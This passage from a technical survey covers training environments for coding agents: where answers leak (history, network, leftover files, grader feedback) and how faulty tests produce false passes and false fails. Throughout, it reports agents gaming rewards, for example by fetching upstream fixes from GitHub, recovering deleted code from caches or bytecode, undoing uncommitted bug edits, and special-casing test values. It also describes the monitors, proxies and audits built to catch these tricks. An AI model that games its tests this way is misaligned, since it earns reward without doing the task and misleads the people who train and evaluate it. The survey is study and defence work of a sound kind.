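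These tasks can expire too. Datacurve published the hidden tests and a reference solution for each DeepSWE task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that once such material is public, it can end up in training data, search tools and collections of examples. So a newly written task, like a November issue, is fresh for models whose training data ends before the benchmark came out.

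The original project may also later add the feature that a task asks for. For example, a task author might ask for Julian calendar support because the calendar library lacks it, and one of the library's own developers might add it a year later. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another benchmark with tasks written by experts, monitors the original projects for changes that overlap with its solutions. It also compared its tasks with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks involve the same part of a program as a public one.

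## Which leaks each method closes and which it leaves open

Each of these tasks has an answer somewhere, whether an upstream fix, the original code or a solution the task's author wrote. The source of the tasks affects where the answer is and how easily an agent can reach it.

The table compares seven task sources across the five places where an agent can find the answer. "Open" means the answer is there unless the environment's builder removes it or blocks access to it. Entries in italics are inferred from how the tasks work, without an experiment or audit to support them.

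| Source of tasks | Model's memory | Local history | Network | Leftover files | Grader's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined task | open | open | open | open | depends on the grader |
| Injected bug | *partly open* | open | *open* | *open* | depends on the grader |
| Reversed pull request | *open* | *open, in two places* | *open, in two places* | *open* | *depends on the grader* |
| Feature deletion | *partly open* | *open* | *open* | open | *depends on the grader* |
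| R2E-Gym | *open* | *probably open* | *open* | *open* | *depends on the grader* |
| SWE-rebench | closed while fresh | *probably open* | open | *open* | depends on the grader |
| Private or newly written | *closed until published* | *usually closed* | *closed until published* | *usually closed* | *depends on the grader* |

### Memory and local history

The file-guessing test by Prathifkumar and colleagues is good evidence that models remember old benchmark bugs, though it didn't cover R2E-Gym's commits. A SWE-rebench task is protected from memorization only while it is newer than the model's training data. A private or newly written task is protected until somebody publishes it.

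Nobody has repaired an injected bug in public, so a model can't remember the repair, but it may well remember the original code. SWE-smith chose its projects from the most downloaded Python packages, and every fork and release of such a package repeats the same functions. A model could have read the correct `days_in_february` hundreds of times and the leap-day fix only once or twice. It would still have to connect a complaint it has never seen with the right file. How much remembering the code helps is unknown, because the file-guessing tests used only real bug reports.

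A deleted feature is similar, but the model has more code to recall. A reversed pull request gives the model the most to recall, because the old fix and its discussion are public along with the original code.

Published collections also get into training data. SWE-smith's records have been online since 2025, and each contains the change that introduced the bug, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers, though the trainer can generate a new batch for a few cents per bug.

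Builders who clean a repository's local history often delete only the commits made after the base commit. In a mined task, this removes the upstream fix. It would do the same for R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, though Liu and colleagues' account implies that at least one of the two still had its full history when they received it. In a task with an injected bug, the original code is older than the bug, so it remains after the clean-up. In *SWE-smith*, it is in the commit just before the bug.

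When a bug is made by reversing a pull request, the old fix remains earlier in the repository's history as a second answer. Wei and colleagues rely on such fixes being easy to find, since they instruct the injector to search the history for words such as "fix" and "bug". A solver that still had the history could run the same search.

Private code may have this problem too, because a company's repository normally contains the change the programmer accepted. A newly written task has no such change in its repository unless the task's author committed one.

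### The network and leftover files

An agent with network access can find the upstream fix for a mined task, an R2E-Gym task or a SWE-rebench task. For an injected bug, it can find only the original code. That code is in the repository and the released packages, and often on the project's website too, because common documentation tools can publish the source next to the manual.

The original code is also easier to use than a later version with an upstream fix. If an agent downloads the current calendar library to solve a mined task from 2021, the two versions may differ in thousands of lines, and the agent has to work out which of them repair leap days. An injected bug is the only difference between the agent's copy and the original, so comparing the two reveals the answer. The right pandas snapshot would solve all 2,277 pandas tasks in SWE-smith. This is an inference from the task format,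 and it doesn't show how often agents do it.

Leftover files raise the same problem. If the builder installs or runs the project before adding the bug, the container may keep a compiled or cached copy of the original code. Other software in the container can also include a copy. For example, SWE-smith includes bugs in Pygments, and pip, the usual installer for Python packages, has shipped with a partial copy of Pygments.

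The best evidence that agents use such files comes from feature deletion. Cursor describes two cases from the training of Composer 2.5. In one, the model found a cache left behind by a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. Cursor found both with monitoring agents but doesn't report how often such cases occurred. The first is fairly mild, since a good task description would have included the signature.

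Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in *Maco-RL*, a study of training on several kinds of task at once. In their CodeWorld tasks, an agent writes a feature from a requirements document, but some containers still held the finished code in build folders, packaged releases, duplicate source folders or package-manager caches. In one early run, agents exploited these copies in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones, so an attempt that used a copy was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't.

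These tasks were also hard. A smaller model failed all eight attempts on 82% of them during screening, so solving them honestly rarely earned a reward. The researchers removed the copies and protected the test files from tampering.

The last column of the table depends little on where the tasks come from, because a grader can reveal too much about any task, and a careful grader can prevent this for all of them. SWE-smith's original format, however, makes this leak worse by leaving the failing tests in the agent's copy of the project.

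### The Avalon-M1 audit

Appendix K of *Avalon-M1*, a November 2026 paper from the company General Reasoning, covers several of these collections in a single training run. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in groups of up to nine agents. It used 147 environments, many of which did not involve repairing bugs. The team checked the environments before training but found many of the faults only when agents exploited them.

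It ran an audit every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. For every session, it extracted the tool results, rewards, errors and reason for stopping, and then made four kinds of checks:

- It looked for impossible records, such as two final results in one session.
- It counted the sessions lost to technical failures.
- It searched the agents' actions and the replies they received for signs of a leak, such as reading the grader's files, looking up later commits or downloading from a code host.
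- It looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer earned credit. It also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they really did.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, some form of the reference answer had reached the model, mostly through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's reply. In 14, agents could recover a solution from files, history or the network, or could change something the grader trusted.

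A dataset can be sound and still leak after somebody has packaged it for a training run, so it matters where each fault arose.

| Collection | What the team found | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | The bug was an unsaved edit that Git could undo | packaging |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Each failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests | probably packaging |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 11 of the 19 full rewards involved network fetches | public fixes in the dataset, network access in the run |
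| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | The history included the upstream fix | unclear |
| MiMo coding tasks | In 519 of 2,698 tasks, the finished code was on another branch | unclear |

In the SWE-smith environment, the February bug was an uncommitted change, so an agent could use Git to see and discard it without reading the issue text. SWE-smith's published procedure commits the bug, so this mistake came from the packaging. Committing the bug is only a little safer, because an agent can still go back one commit.

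In the SWE-rebench V2 environment, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests with the result of each. A name like `test_1900_is_not_leap` would almost give away the century bug, and an agent that could submit again would see which tests its latest change had fixed. The dataset has to store these names so that the grader can use them. The software around the dataset normally controls what the agent sees, so the leak probably came from that software rather than the dataset, although *Avalon-M1* doesn't say who wrote it. The feedback now contains only correctness, scores and counts.

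The network fetches were possible partly because the dataset is designed around public fixes, and partly because the training run had network access. Fetches occurred in 11 of the 19 full rewards, which is too small a sample for a precise rate but shows that the problem was more than an occasional accident.

*Avalon-M1* doesn't explain whether the full histories of SWE-Gym and OpenSWE and the MiMo branches came with the published containers or with the team's own set-up. The team also found R2E-Gym tasks with an empty issue text, which isn't a leak but leaves an agent little to do except guess or look for the answer.

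The team fixed the histories by rebuilding each repository so that nothing after the task's commit was reachable. It also changed several environments that had stored hidden tests where agents could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named folder at submission and delete them afterwards.

### How much reward came from fetched answers

*daVinci-Env* (2026) introduced OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments from more than 12,800 Python repositories. After the team closed one route by cleaning up the repository history, agents turned to GitHub in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

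The total reward from each group is the number of sessions multiplied by the average:

- Sessions that fetched the answer: 24 × 0.58 ≈ 13.9
- Other sessions: 42 × 0.05 = 2.1

Sessions that fetched the answer therefore earned 13.9 of about 16.0 units of reward, or 87%. Rounding in the two averages could move this figure up or down by about one percentage point. The average reward over all 66 sessions was 0.24, almost five times the average for sessions without a fetch.

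The comparison is observational because the agents chose whether to fetch. In Gui's experiment, models searched mostly on the harder tasks. If that happened here too, the fetching sessions had harder bugs, and the gap understates how much the download helped. But some of the other sessions may have crashed or run out of time before doing much, which would lower their average for reasons unrelated to fetching.

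Cursor's rerun with a stronger model suggests that some of the fetching sessions might have succeeded without the download, so blocking GitHub might remove less than 87% of the reward. The 87% is still the relevant figure for training, because the reward reinforces what the agent did, including a download it didn't need.

### Sealing the environment instead

If other sources of tasks leave so many leaks open, a trainer could keep the mined tasks, which are at least real bugs, and close their leaks directly. The four main measures are a repository with a single commit, a restricted network, tests added to the container only at grading, and audits of what the agents did. The builder also has to delete leftover files.

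The first measure, which is fairly simple, is to remove the branches, the tags and the link to the original repository. Qwen did this while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, but later in training, agents began to reconnect their copy to GitHub or download the history with other tools. Qwen decided not to cut off the network completely, because agents also need it to set up software, read documentation and install packages.

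Qwen added a rule that blocks any action containing both a repository link and the name of a common download tool, and the agent gets a message that the action is forbidden. After inspecting attempts by hand, Qwen reported that cheating had effectively stopped. During training with this rule, the average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 steps, which Qwen interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

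A rule that checks only the text of an action can miss a leak, because the same code may be available elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* gives an example from Go, whose public package service can supply any later commit of a project. Copies of the project under other owners' names contain the same versions. An agent allowed to install Go packages can therefore download the repaired program as a package.

The Avalon team enforces its limits outside the container, where the agent can't change them. All traffic passes through a proxy server, which checks the address and type of each request. The proxy first refuses requests for the project under repair and its copies, then allows requests for the rest of the package service. It permits broader access during set-up and tightens the rules before the agent's first action.

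Audits are meant to catch whatever the other measures miss. Qwen's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an environment with no later commits, and no network access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still searched the history in 21% of attempts, but those attempts had a pass rate of 57%, compared with an average of 60%. In the 4% of attempts where agents retrieved some form of the solution, the pass rate was 72%. This comparison is also observational, but it suggests that hardening the environment removed the benefit of searching the history and left some other shortcuts usable.

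Qwen then added a monitor to the training itself. It examines each attempt's commands, network connections and opened files for known shortcuts, and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another agent reads a sample of attempts and adds any new tricks to the list. Qwen compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the average shares of attempts:

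| Result of the attempt | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The first model would score almost 8 points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it solved far fewer tasks without a shortcut. The 0.56% is less certain than it looks, because the same monitor was used to shape the training and measure the result. A model that had learned a shortcut the monitor didn't detect would also appear not to use shortcuts. The regular reviews reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

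### What sealing costs

Reducing the repository to a single commit removes the earlier history, which an agent could otherwise use, as programmers do, to find out why a line of code exists. It can also break installation, because some Python projects calculate their version number from Git tags.

Network limits can block honest work as well as cheating. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, studied 112 old security bugs from 84 projects and saw agents search for an issue's number and copy the published fix. But they warn that an agent without permission to install a required library may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Clear instructions can make up for some of the missing information. When they told the agent how to build and test each project, its success at stopping the known attack rose by about 20% for C and C++ programs,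 and by much less for Go and Rust.

Adding the tests only at grading can make a correct repair fail. Le and colleagues describe agents that wrote their own tests in a file the grader's tests also changed. The edits conflicted, and the grader recorded a failure even though the repair was correct. A builder can avoid this by restoring the original test files before adding the grader's tests.

Mistakes like these make evaluation scores too low, and in reinforcement learning they also teach the model to avoid whatever it was doing when the environment failed. *Avalon-M1* makes this point about failed sessions that return a reward of zero. Its safeguards also had errors, and the team had to fix 23 environments with problems such as checks that rejected honest programs or graders that hid results.

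The Avalon team and Qwen both had to keep reading their agents' attempts during training, because the agents kept finding new routes.

### Why injected bugs need most of the same protection

Injected bugs would be a cheap way out of all this if they needed no seal. But they need nearly every part of it:

| Protection | What it does for a mined task | What it does for an injected bug |
|---|---|---|
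| Single-commit repository | removes the upstream fix | removes the original code |
| Restricted network | blocks the pull request and later versions | blocks the original files and released packages |
| Removal of leftover files | removes newer copies of the program | removes copies from before the injection |
| Tests added at grading | keeps out the tests that came with the fix | requires the builder to take existing tests out first |
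| Audits of attempts | find new ways to reach the fix | find new ways to reach the original |

Reducing the repository to a single commit matters more for an injected bug than for a mined task. A mined task's fix is in the later commits, so the builder can delete those and let the agent keep the earlier history. With an injected bug, the earlier history contains the correct code, so the builder has to remove that history or rewrite every old version of the affected code.

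The network rules are simpler because there is no pull request to block, but they still have to cover the project's public repository and its packages. That can be awkward for a popular library, since other software in the container may need a working copy of it.

None of this protection affects the model's memory. In Gui's sealed environment, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the video program FFmpeg had already fixed the bug it was working on. It tried to download the fix and searched the repository for it, found nothing, and then worked out a repair from the code. The seal kept the fix out of reach, but a model that remembered the fix itself could have written it down. Gui counts such recall as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the task begins. A trainer who wants the model to practise finding bugs may disagree, and an audit of commands won't detect recall, because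 remembering requires no command.

The source of the tasks makes the most difference to whether a model can remember the fix. Fresh issues keep the fix out of the model's memory for a limited time. Newly injected bugs have no published fix to remember, although the model may still remember the original code. A trainer could avoid that too by injecting bugs into private code, provided the code stayed private and had enough tests to detect the bugs. The container would still need to be sealed so that the model couldn't recover the original code from the previous commit.

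## How reliable the tests are as a reward

An agent in a sealed container has to write its own repair, and it earns a reward if the repair passes the tests. The tests can mistakenly reward a wrong repair (a false pass) or deny the reward to a correct one (a false fail). How often each error happens depends partly on who wrote the tests and what information they had at the time.

### How a grading mistake affects training

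Suppose the calendar library treats 1900 as a leap year, and an agent makes eight attempts to fix the bug. In two attempts, the agent writes the correct rule for century years. One of the six wrong attempts returns 28 days for February 1900 but still gets 1800 and 2100 wrong. The table shows each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the mean reward of all eight attempts.

| What the tests do | Mean reward | Right attempts | Repair for 1900 only | Other wrong attempts |
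|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade all eight correctly | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Also accept the repair for 1900 only | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Reject one right attempt | 0.125 | +0.875 and −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Reject both right attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the tests check only the year 1900, the second row applies. The partial repair gets the same advantage as the two correct attempts, so training reinforces all three equally.

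The third row could arise if the tests import a helper function, `is_century`, that does not appear in the issue text, and only one of the two correct attempts happens to use that name. Training then rewards the choice of name and discourages an equally good repair. If neither attempt uses the name, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a false fail only makes the trainer discard a good example. A false pass is worse, because the model learns to imitate the wrong repair. In the second row, one of the three attempts the trainer keeps would be a false pass. False passes may also be worse in reinforcement learning. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which systematic false fails mainly delayed learning, while systematic false passes could stall it or make it collapse.

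### Tests written for one particular fix

Mined tasks and SWE-rebench's fresh tasks use tests that a developer wrote for a specific fix. The developer knew how the fix worked and had no reason to make the tests allow for other solutions.

In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to add support for Python's type hints to a diagram tool in pylint, a code checker. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which was introduced in the fix and isn't mentioned in the issue, so any solution that uses another name fails. SWE-bench's builders tried to exclude such tasks but missed this one. Another task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The agent sees only one of the issues, but the tests check all three.

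Tests can also be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a task from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The developer's test removes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only an x value was missing.

People have been trying to remove these faults from SWE-bench since 2024. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers that year to check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. In 2025, Yu and colleagues used a model to write extra tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. They found 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

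Human screening also missed many tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked behaviour that the issue text left out in 18.8%. These were among the hardest tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

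Tests like these can reward a model for what it remembers from training. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't clearly specified in the issue text. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its reasoning it mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never read about the change would have had to guess the name.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and in a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The faults were overly strict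 tests, issue texts that left out requirements, tests that covered too little, and misleading issue texts. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or discarded 480 of its 731 tasks, or 66% (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Of those 480, 247 had problems with the grading software or the container, and many of those repairs only narrowed which tests to run, so the 66% doesn't show that OpenAI's estimate was less than half the true figure. Another 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never stated.

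### Error rates in mined training tasks

Training collections have been checked much less than these benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues audited the mined tasks in SWE-Gym. Two models read every condition that the fail-to-pass tests check and marked any that a correct repair might not meet. For each marked condition, an agent wrote an alternative repair that followed the issue text and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a repair that the agent considered reasonable.

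By this measure, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) have tests that can reject a correct repair. In a blind check of 45 marked conditions, two of the researchers agreed that 33 depended on information the agent didn't have, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

One task, which resembles the eight-attempt example, is to make pandas warn users about an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't include any wording for the warning, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the upstream fix. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only because of the wording. Training therefore encouraged the model to reproduce the developer's sentence, which it could have known from memory.

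To measure false passes, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on tasks they considered free of false fails. They found that 26% of the patches broke something that had worked before. They couldn't classify another 37%, and their method doesn't detect fixes that are incomplete but break nothing.

A model won't have memorized the fix for a recently collected issue, but the issue's tests come from the same source as an old issue's tests. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 tasks pooled from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. An agent wrote plausible wrong patches and graded them with the software used in training. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. In another 4,028 (23%), the tests were too strict or checked something other than the reported problem.

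### Good enough for the tests, but not for the project

A patch can fix the reported bug and still be unsuitable for the project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five models. Almost all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they didn't know which patches came from models. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches.

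After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing AI patches. The reasons for rejection included poor style as well as broken code and failure to fix the issue, so this figure is not a false-pass rate. The models also had only one try, whereas human developers can revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

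The study shows that a training reward based only on tests is the same for a clear two-line repair and a confusing forty-line one, as long as both pass. Injected bugs have the same limitation, since their graders also check only whether tests pass.

METR also looked for false fails by having maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the tests had rejected. The maintainers found valid patches for only one issue. This rate looks much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 20%.

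### Tests that existed before the bug

The tests for an injected bug passed on the original code, so restoring that code will normally make them pass again. They also check behaviour the program already had. If a test calls `days_in_february`, other code in the library probably calls it too, and the agent can find the name there. False failures caused by names the task description doesn't state should therefore be less common than in tasks mined from old fixes, at least when the bug is small.

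SWE-smith's tests can still reject correct repairs. Suppose a bug removes the check that rejects negative years, and the test expects the exact error message. An agent may restore the check but word the message differently, and so fail the test. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

SWE-smith's filter proves only that at least one test detects the bug. If a bug swaps the two blocks in `days_in_february` and the only test is for February 2023, an agent can pass by making the function always return 28, which is wrong for 2024.

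In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured such false passes in the 5,016 successful attempts that SWE-smith's creators used to fine-tune their own model. Rajan compared 873 submitted patches with the original code by running both on the same inputs. About 19% behaved differently on a case that the issue text described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A model reviewed the differences and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. The figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either of two model reviewers judged wrong, but no person checked the models' judgments.

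One wrong patch special-cased the exact value that the test checked. Such a patch is easier to write when the agent can read the test, as it can in SWE-smith's original format. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, warns that training reward on SWE-smith therefore measures something different from performance on tasks with hidden tests.

### What happens when the issue text contains the test

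An experiment in *SWE-smith* shows how pointing an agent to the test changes what a model learns. The researchers gave each of 600 reversed pull requests four kinds of issue text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks. For each kind of text, they fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 259 successful attempts, keeping the number equal for a fair comparison. They then tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

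| Issue text | Successful attempts collected | Resolve rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Written by a model | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Original human issue | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |

The resolve rates are too close to rank the four texts. Model-written issue texts seem to work about as well as human ones, though a difference might not show up with a small model that solves so few tasks.

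The change in behaviour is much clearer. The model trained on model-written texts tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 test runs, while the one trained on texts containing the test did so in only 127. An agent that already has a failing test doesn't need to write one, so the successful attempts contained few examples of writing tests. That skill matters in ordinary use because bug reports rarely come with a test.

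If the researchers used SWE-smith's usual format, the failing tests were already in the agent's copy of the project in all four versions, and leaving them there had less effect than quoting one in the issue text. Reinforcement learning might give a different result, because a model that found the tests on its own would earn more reward by using them.

### Tests and issue texts written by models

Running R2E-Gym's model-written tests on the fixed code catches only some of the model's mistakes about what the code should do. Suppose the tests are based on the mistaken assumption that no century year is a leap year. A test that expects 28 days in February 2000 fails on the correct code, so the builder can discard it. But the correct code passes a test that covers only 1700, 1800 and 1900, and so does a repair that gets 2000 wrong.

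The check against the fixed code is essential, however. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of the tests failed on the upstream fix. This rate may not apply to R2E-Gym, where the model had a different task, but it shows how unreliable model-written tests can be without that check.

Rajan also checked 485 successful attempts at R2E-Gym tasks and judged 5.4% to be false passes. The sample covers five projects and doesn't separate developer-written tests from model-written ones, so it can't show which are better.

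These rates look much lower than the 26% for SWE-Gym, but the studies counted different things:

| Study | Tasks | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | tasks whose tests reject a correct repair | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, audited tasks | passing patches that damage working behaviour | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | tasks whose tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 30% |
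| Rajan | SWE-smith | passing patches that are wrong on a case in the issue text | 6.9% |
| Rajan | R2E-Gym | passing patches that are wrong on a case in the issue text | 5.4% |

Rajan looked for errors in the behaviour the issue text describes, and Zhang and colleagues looked for damage elsewhere. A patch can easily have one fault without the other. The 30% is the share of tasks in which a deliberate search found a wrong patch, so it depends on the searcher. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan found wrong patches for 22% with Claude Sonnet 4 and for 58% with the stronger Sonnet 5.5. The table therefore can't show whether injected bugs have more reliable tests than mined ones.

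Faults in a model-written issue text also affect the reward. In 15 of the harmless differences in the SWE-smith data, the agent's patch followed the issue text more closely than the original code did, and a stricter grader might have rejected the patch for that reason. *Avalon-M1* reports the most extreme fault, empty issue texts, in R2E-Gym.

### How accurate the automatic quality labels are

Badertdinov and colleagues compared the automatic labels in the first version of SWE-rebench with 413 human ratings:

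| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tests are fair | 67% | 56% |
| Whether the issue is clear | 79% | 80% |
| Whether the task is hard | 81% | 76% |

The second column follows from the number of examples in each class. The clarity label has high accuracy, but no higher than calling every issue clear would, and it identified only 20% of the issues that people had rated unclear. The label for fair tests is somewhat informative, but it is wrong a third of the time.

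In a trial of the instructions for version 2's clarity filter, 83% of the issues the model flagged were unclear according to human ratings (a precision of 0.83), but the model missed 90% of the unclear issues (a recall of 0.10). Badertdinov and colleagues preferred high precision, which avoids throwing away good tasks. The full filter probably catches more, because any one of its three models can reject a task, but many unclear issues presumably remain.

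### Why filtering by pass rate misses the harmful errors

A simple way to deal with unreliable tests is to drop every task that the model never solves, on the assumption that those tasks are broken or too hard. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that could reject a correct repair, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. The filter therefore removes many broken tasks.

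Faulty tasks that the model never solves do little harm, because a group of eight failures teaches the model nothing. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solves do affect training, and a filter that drops never-solved tasks keeps them. They made up about 17% of the sample and produced almost 20% of the groups with mixed results. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that came from faulty tasks.

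The researchers then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

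Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The scores of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two scores, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. This is fairly good evidence that false fails hold back training, although it comes from one model and one collection. Replacing the never-solved tasks had no clear benefit.

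### Clearer issue texts, hidden tests and extra tests

A builder can repair a false fail by adding the missing requirement to the issue text. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, this raised the model's passes by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. In one task, a single added sentence raised passes from zero to seven. This doesn't always work, since the added text may give away the solution or leave other faults in place. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the researchers' standards.

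Dan and colleagues had engineers check revised instructions for ambiguity. After one engineer revised an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a repair from the text alone. The team accepted the revision only if that repair passed the hidden tests.

Clear issue texts matter even more if the builder hides the tests for an injected bug from the agent. Suppose a SWE-smith task combines the February bug with a bug in the weekday names, and the issue text mentions only February. An agent that can run the failing tests will notice both bugs. Without the tests, an agent that correctly fixes only the February bug gets no reward, because the weekday tests still fail. This could happen often with combined bugs, because the model that writes the issue text receives the code of only one failing test.

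Extra tests can reduce false passes, but their effect on training is less certain. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of their audited tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes in a sample, but models trained with them scored about the same as models trained without them. The scores may have missed an improvement, because the benchmarks' own tests also pass wrong patches. Rajan found wrong patches that passed in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues reported higher scores after strengthening weak tests, but their results came from single training runs.

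Even faulty tests can produce a useful reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym tasks without correcting the tests or issue texts, and its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. A run on a curated selection from three collections reached 65.0%. The two runs differed in more than test quality, but the first achieved most of the improvement without any corrections.

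The time needed for checking also limits these remedies. Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours of engineers' time to check SWE-bench Pro tasks, and at that rate SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks would take more than 27,000 hours. A model could do a rougher check that takes engineers much less time. In the SWE-Gym audit, two models read the tests before anyone ran an alternative repair, and their first verdicts matched the final ones on 91% and 95% of tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks selected this way works as well as training on fully audited ones.

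## Whether manufactured bugs resemble real ones and train agents as well

An agent can earn every reward without cheating and still learn little of use if its training tasks differ from the work it will do later. This risk is greatest with injected bugs, because most of them were made only to supply training tasks, whereas R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench tasks start from changes that developers chose to make.

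### Size and difficulty

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, built a training set from both kinds of task. They collected 18,409 mined tasks using SWE-rebench's filters and injected another 13,710 bugs with two of SWE-smith's methods, blind rewrites and syntax-tree rules. The averages are far apart:

| Average per task | Mined | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Words of issue text | 135 | 168 |
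| Files the reference solution changes | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate places it changes | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Lines it changes | 138.0 | 18.8 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Pass-to-pass tests | 74.6 | 41.2 |

The injected bugs were also easier. The teacher model produced 27 passing attempts for every 100 mined tasks and 66 for every 100 injected ones.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of methods, since both damage one function or class at a time. A few enormous fixes probably raise the mined averages too, as they do in SWE-bench-Live. The gap disappears when the injected bugs are compared with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most researchers use to test their agents, instead of an unfiltered collection of pull requests. Sonwane and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 changed files in both SWE-bench Verified and their SWE-smith sample, and 2.6 in R2E-Gym. Their own feature-addition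 bugs are less typical, with an average of 4.2 files. Chen and colleagues found that the bugs from SWE-at-Scale change about 19 lines on average, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified.

Difficulty is harder to compare because a resolve rate depends on more than the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66% of the SWE-smith sample, 64% of R2E-Gym, 55% of the bugs that an agent had deliberately planted and 41% of the feature-addition bugs. Sonwane and colleagues take the 41% rate as a sign of quality. But some of those tasks come from tests that fail after any change to a stored list, so even a skilled agent can fail them.

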